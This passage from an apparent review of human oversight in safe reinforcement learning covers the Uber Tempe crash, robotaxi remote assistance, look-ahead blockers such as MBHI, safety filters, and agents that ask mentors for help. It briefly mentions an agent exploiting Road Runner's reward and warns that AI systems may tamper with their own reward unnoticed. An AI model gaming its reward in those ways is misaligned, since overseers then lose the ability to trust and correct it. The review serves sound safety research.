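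The operator had enough time to stop the car. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would have stopped it within about 22 metres. That left 85 of the 107 metres, or a little over four seconds, to notice the woman, decide what to do and start braking. Nothing blocked the view. When the police re-created the scene at night under the same lighting, an officer driving the car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

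The danger was also easy for a person to recognise. Uber's operators had practised with motorised pedestrian dummies, and they told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The software's designers had not allowed for such pedestrians. An attentive human overseer should be most useful when the designers have left something out, as they had here.

However, the operator was looking down. According to phone records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, and once looked there for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator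 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB describes such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop checking a system because it usually works. The operator had good reason to expect an uneventful drive, since she had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. At the Pong overseer's rate of one judgement every 0.8 seconds, the 31.5 minutes of movement before the crash would amount to about 2,400 judgements, and almost all of them would be that the car could continue. The high ratio of safe to catastrophic observations, which makes labelling time-consuming, also gives the overseer very little to do, and the job becomes more tedious as the agent improves.

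One employee's carelessness is only part of the explanation. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Investigators found no evidence that she was tired or intoxicated, although nobody tested her for drugs. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its rule against using phones. There may have been many more, because Uber checked video infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. These figures indicate that a weakly enforced rule against distraction was not enough, but they do not establish how often an overseer's attention lapses. An operator without a television show might have watched the road for longer.

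### Too little time to decide

The Tempe operator would have had far less time if she had relied on the software to warn her. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 21 metres to stop. A driver would have had to start braking within a tenth of a second to avoid hitting her. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. That is a single measurement, and the situation may not have been urgent, but three seconds is about thirty times as long as a driver would have had in the emergency. An overseer of a fast-moving car therefore has to watch continuously and anticipate danger, which the Tempe operator did not do.

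Atari games are also too fast for a human overseer at full speed. They run at 60 frames per second, and the Space Invaders agent in HIRL chose an action every fourth frame. The overseer would have had 0.067 seconds for each decision, less than the 0.1-second minimum that Saunders and colleagues assume, so the games had to run more slowly.

A rushed intervention can also cause harm. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the remaining four, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle but hit a parked car. Blocking an action is safe only if the overseer can find a safe replacement, and on a road the overseer may have only a moment to do so.

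### Dangers the person does not recognise

Extra time and attention don't help an overseer who doesn't know that an action is dangerous. The driver in Xu and colleagues' example, who brakes on a feeling, can judge danger only as well as past experience allows. A car that brakes as hard as the one in Tempe needs about 22 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). On ice with a tenth of the grip, it would need about 220 metres. A driver who has never driven on ice might watch the road with full attention and still brake 150 metres too late.

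By then the catastrophe has become non-local, so the overseer would have had to recognise a danger before it looked like one. The errors Saunders and colleagues found in their Road Runner labels are harder to explain. The researchers knew what counted as a death, so inattention is a plausible cause, but some frames may have been difficult to judge.

These causes of failure need different remedies. A person's attention can improve if they have fewer decisions to make, for example because the system consults them on only some. That does not give them longer for each decision or teach them about dangers such as ice. Training can help people recognise more dangers, but only those the trainers know about.

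### Remote staff for self-driving cars in 2026

By 2026, several companies were operating driverless cars and trucks on public roads. The people who support these vehicles mostly work remotely, and most of them do not watch the road. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The fleet drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026).

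Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that these assistants do not monitor the cars. A car sends a question in an ambiguous situation, such as when it meets an obstacle, and an assistant answers within seconds. The car can reject the answer, and often resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo says these requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which the car handles itself.

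This is almost the reverse of human blocking, because the person proposes something and the software can veto it. One obvious obstacle to watching every car is the labor required. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, their four million miles a week take 200,000 hours of driving. Watching all of it would require 5,000 full-time overseers, even if they never took a break. The 70 assistants on duty provide fewer than 12,000 hours a week.

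Waymo also argues that its cars do not need someone watching. It reports that in 127 million miles without a driver, they were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If this is right, a person who watched the road as well as an average driver might add little safety. But the figure is Waymo's own. It also describes a system that Waymo had already developed and tested for years, so it is not evidence that an agent at the start of its training could do without an overseer.

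Some companies still keep people in the driving task. Motional's cars typically still operated with human supervision on board in early 2026, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Markey's office on seven companies. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, but only when it is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. This kind of takeover is meant for moving a stuck car out of the way and would be no use in an emergency at normal speed.

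Distance would also make remote blocking slower. The average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that disclosed it, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. At the speed of the car in Tempe, a vehicle travels 10 metres in half a second. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

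Official data on how much these cars depend on people are scarce. Markey's office asked all seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all refused to say. It also found no federal standards for remote assistance. The companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

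Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether the images from the car were out of date. Waymo requires only a local licence for its assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. A US licence would not have helped if the images were late, and better images would not have helped if the assistant did not know the rule about school buses. Until the cause is known, the incident mainly shows that software meant to catch a person's mistake can miss it.

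### Can the person be made more dependable?

One option is to slow the environment down. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash. At the lower speed, a driver who sees a pedestrian 107 metres ahead has about nine seconds to start braking, instead of four. But slowing down makes training take longer. At 0.8 seconds per decision, 100 million decisions would take two and a half years, even without breaks. Saunders and colleagues add that some real tasks are inherently fast, so nobody can slow them down.

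Shorter shifts are meant to prevent fatigue. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to ten hours. Afterwards, it limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. These limits are sensible, but they would not have prevented the crash. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes when it happened, and her attention had already lapsed.

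The remote-assistance companies also manage fatigue, but their schedules are quite different. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break, while Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts. These workers respond to requests, so we can learn little from their hours about how long someone can watch a car that rarely needs help.

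A second overseer can catch what the first one misses. Uber originally had two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after introducing a tablet that made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person and said this let it operate more cars. According to Fortune (2019), the change came less than five months before the crash, and other companies such as Cruise used two people. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and made testing less safe. A second operator would have had a good chance of noticing the television show, even if they had not seen the pedestrian.

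Two people are less reliable than they would be if their misses were independent. If each misses one danger in 100, independence would mean that both miss only one in 10,000. But suppose half of each person's misses are dangers that neither can recognise. Both will then miss at least one in 200, so adding the second person at most halves the number of misses. Their attention may also lapse at the same time, because both are sitting through the same uneventful drive.

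An automatic safeguard doesn't get bored, so it is likely to fail in different situations than a person would. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and removed the one-second delay from its own system. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This was Uber's own test of a case its engineers already knew about, so it does not show how the software would handle an unforeseen one.

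Finally, someone can review the overseer's work afterwards. This works well for training a blocker, because a wrong label does no further harm once it is corrected. In Road Runner, there were far fewer deaths after 20 minutes of corrections. Review can't undo a catastrophe, but it can prevent later ones if it reveals that an overseer has stopped paying attention. Uber's new cameras sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, and send a report to a supervisor. The car in Tempe already had a camera facing the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of her before the crash.

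## Can a blocker that looks ahead prevent more catastrophes?

A blocker that predicts several steps ahead can prevent non-local catastrophes, which a one-step blocker detects only when it is too late to act. In simulated tasks, looking ahead has led to far fewer catastrophes. But the protection depends on how accurate the predictions are, and the agent has to learn to predict from experience that may be dangerous.

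### How far ahead is far enough?

In the puck task of Xu and colleagues, how far ahead a blocker must look depends on the puck's braking distance. The puck with weak brakes slows by only 0.002 per step, so it takes thirteen steps to stop from its top speed of 0.025 units per step. If each step first changes the speed and then moves the puck, it travels 0.023 + 0.021 + … + 0.001 = 0.144 units before it stops. A one-step blocker intervenes only when the next step would enter the black area, which at top speed is at most 0.025 units away. Even with full braking from then on, the puck slides about 0.12 units into the area. For the puck with strong brakes, which stops at once, looking one step ahead is enough.

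The blocker doesn't have to look thirteen steps ahead, because a puck that isn't braking covers 0.144 units in less than six steps. If the blocker simulates the puck moving at top speed for ten steps, it detects anything within 0.25 units, which leaves enough room to stop. Xu and colleagues used ten steps for the puck with weak brakes and one step for the other puck.

A person could also solve the problem by labelling as catastrophic every state from which the puck can no longer stop in time. They would have to judge the braking distance for each speed and direction, which is much harder than recognising the black area. With a blocker that looks ahead, the person labels only the catastrophe, and the blocker uses a model of the puck's motion to predict which earlier actions lead to it.

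### A planner with a one-step blocker

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) added planning to the agent but not to the blocker. They used two small grid worlds. In a 4×4 grid, the agent must avoid fire. In Island Navigation, it sees the grid as an image and must not step into water.

The agent first acts at random for 50 episodes to train a *dynamics model*, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. For the next 150 episodes, it uses *model predictive control*. At each step, it generates random sequences of actions, predicts the total reward of each, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Its successful episodes provide a starting point for a model-free policy, which trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks catastrophic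 actions during the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps. A blocker trained on the person's decisions then takes over and judges one action at a time.

Prakash and colleagues trained blockers on data from either their model-based agent or a model-free one, then tested them on held-out data from Island Navigation. *Recall* is the share of catastrophic actions that the blocker stops, and *precision* is the share of blocked actions that are catastrophic.

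| Steps with a person | Recall, model-based data | Recall, model-free data | Precision, model-based data | Precision, model-free data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 69.4% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 81% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Prakash and colleagues' figures average to 98% recall for model-based data and 98.5% for model-free data, although they write that model-based data gave higher recall on average. Precision clearly improved. After 1,000 steps, 19% of the blocks were false alarms with model-based data, compared with 30% with model-free data. They think this is because the model-based agent explored more randomly and so gave the blocker more varied examples. This is plausible, since the person's 25 episodes fall within the agent's 50 random ones.

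They then counted catastrophes over the whole of training, using blockers trained on 1,000 steps.

| Method | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid with planner, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with planner and blocker | 7 | 22 |

On its own, the blocker prevented two thirds of the catastrophes in the first world but only a sixth in the second. This is surprising because the blocker missed just 4% of catastrophic actions in the test. At that miss rate, 157 catastrophes would take about 3,900 attempts, or more than three per episode. This is possible because a stopped agent can try again. Alternatively, the blocker may have missed a much larger share of attempts when the agent reached situations unlike the blocker's training data, a weakness that Prakash and colleagues acknowledge. They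 do not report the number of attempts, which would settle the question.

In both worlds, planning alone reduced catastrophes more than the blocker alone did. The hybrid agent learned the task faster, so it probably made fewer dangerous attempts. These experiments don't test whether looking ahead prevents non-local catastrophes, because an agent that moves one square at a time can always stop at the water's edge.

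### How MBHI checks the future

The method of Xu and colleagues, which they call MBHI, builds the prediction into the blocker. Before each action, it goes through four steps:

1. Four dynamics models each predict where the agent's current policy would take it over the next several steps.
2. Four blockers estimate the probability of a catastrophe at every imagined step. They learn from the same human labels but start from different random weights. With four dynamics models and four blockers, there are sixteen estimates per step, and MBHI averages them.
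3. MBHI takes the highest of these averages and compares it with a threshold. If it reaches the threshold, MBHI blocks the action the agent is about to take.
4. A planner supplies a replacement action, and the whole check starts again at the next step.

Suppose the averages for five imagined steps are 0.01, 0.05, 0.40, 0.97 and 0.98. The highest, 0.98, exceeds the threshold of 0.96 that Xu and colleagues used for the puck, so MBHI blocks the current action even though the danger is still several steps away. If the policy would turn the puck aside in time, the imagined path would avoid the black area and MBHI would allow the action.

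A threshold of 0.96 requires near unanimity. If fifteen of the sixteen estimates are 1 and the other is 0, the average is only 0.94 and the blocker allows the action. Averaging can also miss a crash if the dynamics models agree that it is coming but disagree about when. If two of them predict contact with a thin obstacle only at step 6 and the other two only at step 7, neither step's average exceeds 0.5. This problem is less likely to show up with a wide obstacle, because an imagined puck stays inside it for several steps. MBHI's high threshold reduces false alarms but allows more misses, unlike the low threshold in HIRL.

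The replacement planner samples 128 sequences of ten actions, adjusts them to raise their predicted score, and samples again around the best ones, for five rounds in total. The score combines the predicted reward, the predicted probability of a catastrophe, and a measure of how different the imagined states are from stored unsafe ones.

The printed formula for this score appears to contain a sign error. It adds the probability of a catastrophe, and the planner looks for the highest score, so with everything else equal it would choose a more dangerous path over a safer one. According to the paper's text, the score should guide the agent away from unsafe regions, so an implementation of MBHI should almost certainly subtract this term.

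### Penalties and exploration in MBHI

HIRL penalises the agent when it blocks an action. In MBHI, whether an action is blocked depends on everything the policy would do afterwards, so Xu and colleagues instead attach a penalty to the state, which grows with the blockers' average estimate B:

- If B is below a bound, the penalty is c_low × B.
- If B is at or above the bound, the penalty is c_high × B.

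For the puck, the bound is 0.92, c_low is 1 and c_high is 100. The agent therefore loses 0.91 points when the estimate is 0.91 and 93 points when it is 0.93, almost as many as the 100 points it earns for reaching the target. A lower bound slowed learning without further reducing the number of catastrophes.

Xu and colleagues also tried blocking without any penalty. They estimate that an agent that hadn't learned to avoid the black area would move the puck across it on about a quarter of trips. With 100 points for reaching the target and −100 for a catastrophe, that agent would average 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 points. Their agents scored somewhat more than 50 because the blockers sometimes failed and the agents learned from the catastrophes that followed.

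To improve the dynamics models, MBHI gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the models disagree. It multiplies this bonus by (1 − B)^α, so the bonus shrinks near danger. With α = 1 and B = 0.9, a tenth of the bonus remains. This gives the agent little reason to explore dangerous regions, but it also leaves the dynamics models with less training data from those regions, and their predictions matter most close to an obstacle.

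### Results in five simulated tasks

Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with three methods that have no overseer: the model-free methods PPO and DDPG, and STEVE, the model-based method that MBHI builds on. They also adapted HIRL to use STEVE, with the same blockers and replacement planner as MBHI. The main difference is that this version of HIRL looks only one step ahead. They ran every method with five random seeds.

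| Task | Catastrophe | Steps MBHI looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Puck with weak brakes | Entering the black area | 10 |
| Puck with strong brakes | Entering the black area | 1 |
| Two-link arm reaching for a target | Touching a vertical bar | 8 |
| Four-legged robot between two barriers | Crossing a barrier | 10 |
| Four-legged robot with an obstacle ahead | Hitting the obstacle | 10 |

MBHI came close to zero catastrophes in the two puck tasks. In the other three, it did better than the baselines but did not eliminate catastrophes. HIRL worked well for the puck with strong brakes, where the catastrophe is locally avoidable, but did not protect the agent effectively in the other tasks. HIRL still caused far fewer catastrophes than STEVE, which Xu and colleagues attribute to keeping unsafe experiences in a separate part of the replay buffer. Since MBHI and HIRL used the same blockers and planner,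 the difference between them for the puck with weak brakes is good evidence that looking ahead helps, although MBHI's graded penalty and exploration bonus may have contributed.

A low catastrophe count can also be misleading. PPO had few catastrophes for much of its training in the last task, but only because the robot had not yet learned to walk as far as the obstacle. Once it had, the number rose suddenly.

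Human labelling took only about 3 hours for the puck and arm tasks and about 5 hours for the four-legged robot, or roughly 108,000 and 180,000 labels at 0.1 seconds each. To get enough examples of catastrophes in that time, Xu and colleagues hid the negative reward for catastrophes from the agent, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid them, and started some episodes near the obstacle. Both measures are easy in a simulator, but using them on a real road would mean deliberately driving towards pedestrians.

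The labels were also as simple as possible, since only the obstacle counted as unsafe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the blocker's performance is sensitive to its settings, and that someone has to understand the task well enough to choose how far it looks ahead. For the puck, looking further ahead than necessary required more computation but otherwise made little difference. Not looking far enough ahead would bring back the original problem.

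A more basic limitation is that MBHI cannot look ahead until it has a dynamics model. In the experiments, the agent took 100,000 random steps to collect training data for this model, and the published algorithm has no safety check during this phase. A one-step blocker could check these steps, but it would miss non-local catastrophes. A real robot would need safe data from another source, such as recordings of people doing the task.

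### Is there still a way out?

MBHI predicts whether the agent's current policy leads to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. It doesn't determine whether some other action could still prevent one. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, calculate this directly. They give each state s a safety value:

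V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the actions available in s, each of which leads to a next state s′. The function ℓ is negative if s is a failure and positive otherwise. V(s) is therefore negative if s is a failure, or if every action leads to a state with a negative value.

A fast puck one step from the black area hasn't failed yet, so ℓ might be 1. But if every action takes it into the area, where V is −1, its value is also −1. As with the fast car, the reasoning continues backwards until it reaches a state where some action still leads to safety, so nobody has to choose a number of steps.

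Nakamura and colleagues apply the formula to camera images with a *world model*, a dynamics model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ. The resulting *safety filter* lets the robot's normal policy act while the predicted next state has a high enough value, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest value. The list is still too long to calculate V exactly, so they estimate it by reinforcement learning on sequences generated by the world model. For a simulated car, they limited these sequences to 25 steps because longer ones drifted away from the model's training data.

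In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one example where the red blocks fell, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they were lying down. Over 50 attempts, the look-ahead filter reduced the share in which a red block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

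They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that handled an open bag of sweets. For a policy that tended to lift the bag by the wrong end, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a drop from 11 to 4 out of 15. When the filtered policy did spill, it lost less than 5% of the sweets in all but one case. The training data included 150 demonstrations in which the operators spilled sweets, so this method too learned from failures that had already happened.

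Both methods learn a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the definition while the robot is in use by giving the filter an image of the situation to avoid. During training, the filter treats any image from its training data as a possible danger.

### When the predictions are wrong

A world model can predict that a dangerous action will turn out well. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery region that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters they tested intervened too late, and the car crashed.

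A common safeguard is to train several models and distrust their predictions when they differ. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats states where this happens as unsafe. In the slippery region, however, the models' predictions still matched, because all the models had learned from the same data, in which the car always moved at its normal speed, and so made the same mistake. MBHI could fail in the same way, because its four dynamics models also learn from shared experience and it blocks only when nearly all of its estimates indicate danger.

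Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. Larger errors widen the radius, so the filter rarely interferes while the predictions are good and intervenes earlier as they get worse.

The method adjusts the radius with the aim of keeping a fixed share of errors outside it, 20% in the tests. It does this through a running level α, which starts at 0.2. A lower α means a larger radius. α drops by 0.04 after each error outside the radius and rises by 0.01 after each error inside it. The two changes balance when one error in five falls outside.

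Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the radius is too small. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, the limit for a run of T steps is 30% + 17/T, and it holds with 95% probability if the run resembles those used for calibration. For 100 steps, this allows errors outside the radius on up to 47% of steps. The theorem is about prediction errors, and they state that the method does not formally guarantee safety. The method also reacts only after it observes an error, so it would help little if the slippery patch began right in front of the obstacle.

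Researchers tested four filters, including a new one, in 480 runs on a robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The runs replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without a filter. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failing throws. When the arm jerked suddenly, only the new filter and the one that avoids unfamiliar states still rescued many. When the model received delayed camera images, the best older filter rescued half as many throws as the new one.

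A filter that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous can also block safe actions. In a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, this kind of filter had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but the arm often stalled and never finished. Such false alarms may be worth accepting when the failure to be avoided is a true catastrophe.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first image and imagined five steps at a time reached its goal in 23% of episodes. Imagining thirty steps raised this to 36%, and checking the real outcome after every action raised it to 52%. These figures measure task success, so they don't directly show how many catastrophes a blocker would miss. They suggest that imagined outcomes quickly become unreliable, and that a longer look-ahead is much more useful when the system corrects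 it with real observations, as MBHI does at each step.

Another approach, used in *StressDream* (2026), is to steer a video world model towards bad outcomes to reveal weaknesses in a robot's policy. The method also predicted failure for some runs that had ended well, although many of these involved risky behaviour and may have succeeded by luck.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

If a world model can simulate catastrophes, people can label them without anyone being in danger. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea. Its method, ReQueST, first trains a dynamics model on existing data. It then generates simulated behaviour, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains a *reward model* to predict the labels. These last three steps repeat until the person is satisfied. The agent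 acts in the real environment only after that, using both models to plan.

ReQueST looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour to show the person:

- Behaviour about which several reward models disagree.
- Behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, which may reveal that it is rewarding something bad.
- Behaviour that the reward model rates very poorly, which provides examples of danger.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

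The search for highly rated behaviour could reveal exploits like the one in Road Runner before the agent tries them, so the person can correct the reward model in time to prevent harm. This works only if the dynamics model can represent the exploit. A model trained without examples of the corner of the Road Runner screen might not have predicted the bird waiting there.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, who labelled states according to a known rule. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner opposite the trap and was tested from a start close to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real behaviour in training never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. The task favoured ReQueST because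 it could query users about any position on the map, even one that the agent couldn't have reached in training. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when its queries were limited to behaviour that was possible according to the dynamics model.

The dynamics model in these experiments learned from random actions, which could be unsafe. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the random actions with careful exploration by people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around a three-dimensional world where the task was to collect apples and, in one version, to avoid falling off the edge. They spent another 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

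Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and trained again, and the resulting agent was about as safe. The agent could therefore learn to avoid a catastrophe without people demonstrating one. However, the ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent collected all three.

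The 170 hours of human work are far more than the few hours that HIRL and MBHI needed, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Most of those hours went into teaching the system how the world behaves. Reddy and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the resulting dynamics model for other tasks in the same environment, which would reduce the human work per task.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST makes the person wait while it computes new questions. In their method, a person plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and can crash there on purpose. The person then compares pairs of clips from these sessions and can give a safety reason for each choice. In one setting, a preference based on safety counts as 1 and an ordinary preference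 as 0.75, so the reward model learns a stronger contrast when one clip is unsafe. In tests with real users on car-racing games, playing in the simulator reduced the computing time, and the safety reasons could make the final agent safer, though they sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety.

Other recent work applies imagined training to robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves robot policies entirely inside a video world model and uses separate signals for task reward and unsafe behaviour. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a world model on a real robot, and the model predicts the probability that the operator will intervene at the next step. The method uses this prediction to steer the policy but keeps it out of the reward so that the operator's habits don't distort the robot's estimates of long-run value.

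Imagined practice works best when danger builds up gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to one in which the cup breaks. People could practise with plastic cups instead, but the model would then have to predict correctly that porcelain breaks. For helicopter flight, only a few experts could explore safely enough to supply the data. The method also assumes that people can recognise unsafe states, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper with their own reward in ways that people cannot recognise.

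## Can the human be called only when needed?

A person who watches every action sees almost only safe ones, and their attention tends to drift. If the agent could detect when it needs help, the person could do other work between calls, and a few people could support many agents. But the protection would then depend on the trigger for the call as well as on the person. If a dangerous situation didn't trigger a call, nobody would be watching to intervene.

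Suppose an agent gets into 1,000 dangerous situations. A bored overseer who watches all the time might catch 900 of them. Someone who comes only when called is likely to be more alert and might handle 99% of the calls correctly. If the agent calls in 95% of the dangerous situations, about 60 will be missed, 50 because the agent didn't call and about 10 because the person made a mistake. If it calls in only 80%, about 208 will be missed. With these numbers, calling is safer than constant watching only if the agent recognises at least 91% of the dangerous situations.

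The agent also has to call the human early enough. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for an answer, but a car at full speed cannot.

### When can an agent safely ask less often?

An agent can avoid the two-door problem by asking for help, because it then doesn't have to try an unknown door itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when an agent can rely on help and still ask for it less and less often. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

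To have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe, the agent needs each step to be 99.9999% safe. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which allows any number of catastrophes in a long enough run. Plaut and colleagues compare the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run with the agent's. They want both the gap between these chances and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to shrink to zero as T grows.

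The agent can ask less often only if an answer in one situation is useful in others. The paper calls this *local generalisation* and defines it as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. L limits how much the probability of avoiding catastrophe can fall, per unit of distance, when the agent copies the mentor's action from another situation. For example, if L is 0.001 per metre and the mentor brakes a certain way 50 metres from an obstacle, braking the same way at 48 metres lowers it by at most 0.002 compared with what the mentor would do there.

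Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalisation and a perfectly safe mentor, any agent whose share of questions shrinks to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides a line of situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. The safe action varies between sections, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

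Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions during a million steps. It has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all million steps without one.

The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a sufficiently simple rule. More exactly, the rule has to come from a known family that an agent could learn in the ordinary way if there were no catastrophes. "Brake if the obstacle is nearer than a certain distance" is such a rule, provided that the situations don't cluster too tightly around the cut-off. The algorithm works as follows:

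1. The agent gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following, and uses the weights to choose one.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action that this rule proposes.
3. If even that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks. Otherwise, it follows the rule.
4. It also asks at random moments, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers.

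The weights keep the number of mistakes low. The comparison with earlier situations limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent takes only actions that the mentor took in a similar situation. Together, they shrink both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of questions to zero as T grows.

### Irreversible environments

This result concerns only safety, so the agent doesn't have to achieve anything. A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), adds a reward and lets the agent's actions permanently change which states it can reach. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent gets permanently stuck somewhere bad, it falls further behind the mentor at every later step.

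Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the earlier safety goal also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the agent's total extra risk is at most R, it loses at most about T × R from ending up in worse states than the mentor would, and at most R from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. With T = 10,000 and R = 0.001, it loses at most about 10 of the 10,000 possible points. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with unlimited states, irreversible mistakes and no resets.

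But the share of questions shrinks very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on this share is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows the bound when all its other factors are 1.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

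Each image that HIRL's blocker received consisted of 25,200 numbers. An agent may ask much less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound on extra risk shrinks no faster. With ten numbers and a million steps, it is about 7, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely useful when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded data would greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to explore every kind of situation with the mentor's help.

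### An advisor who is safe but not always good

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a related result for environments with a finite number of states. Kosoy's agent can let an *advisor* act in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The result requires that the advisor never enter a *trap*, a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can earn, and that it choose the best action with at least some small probability.

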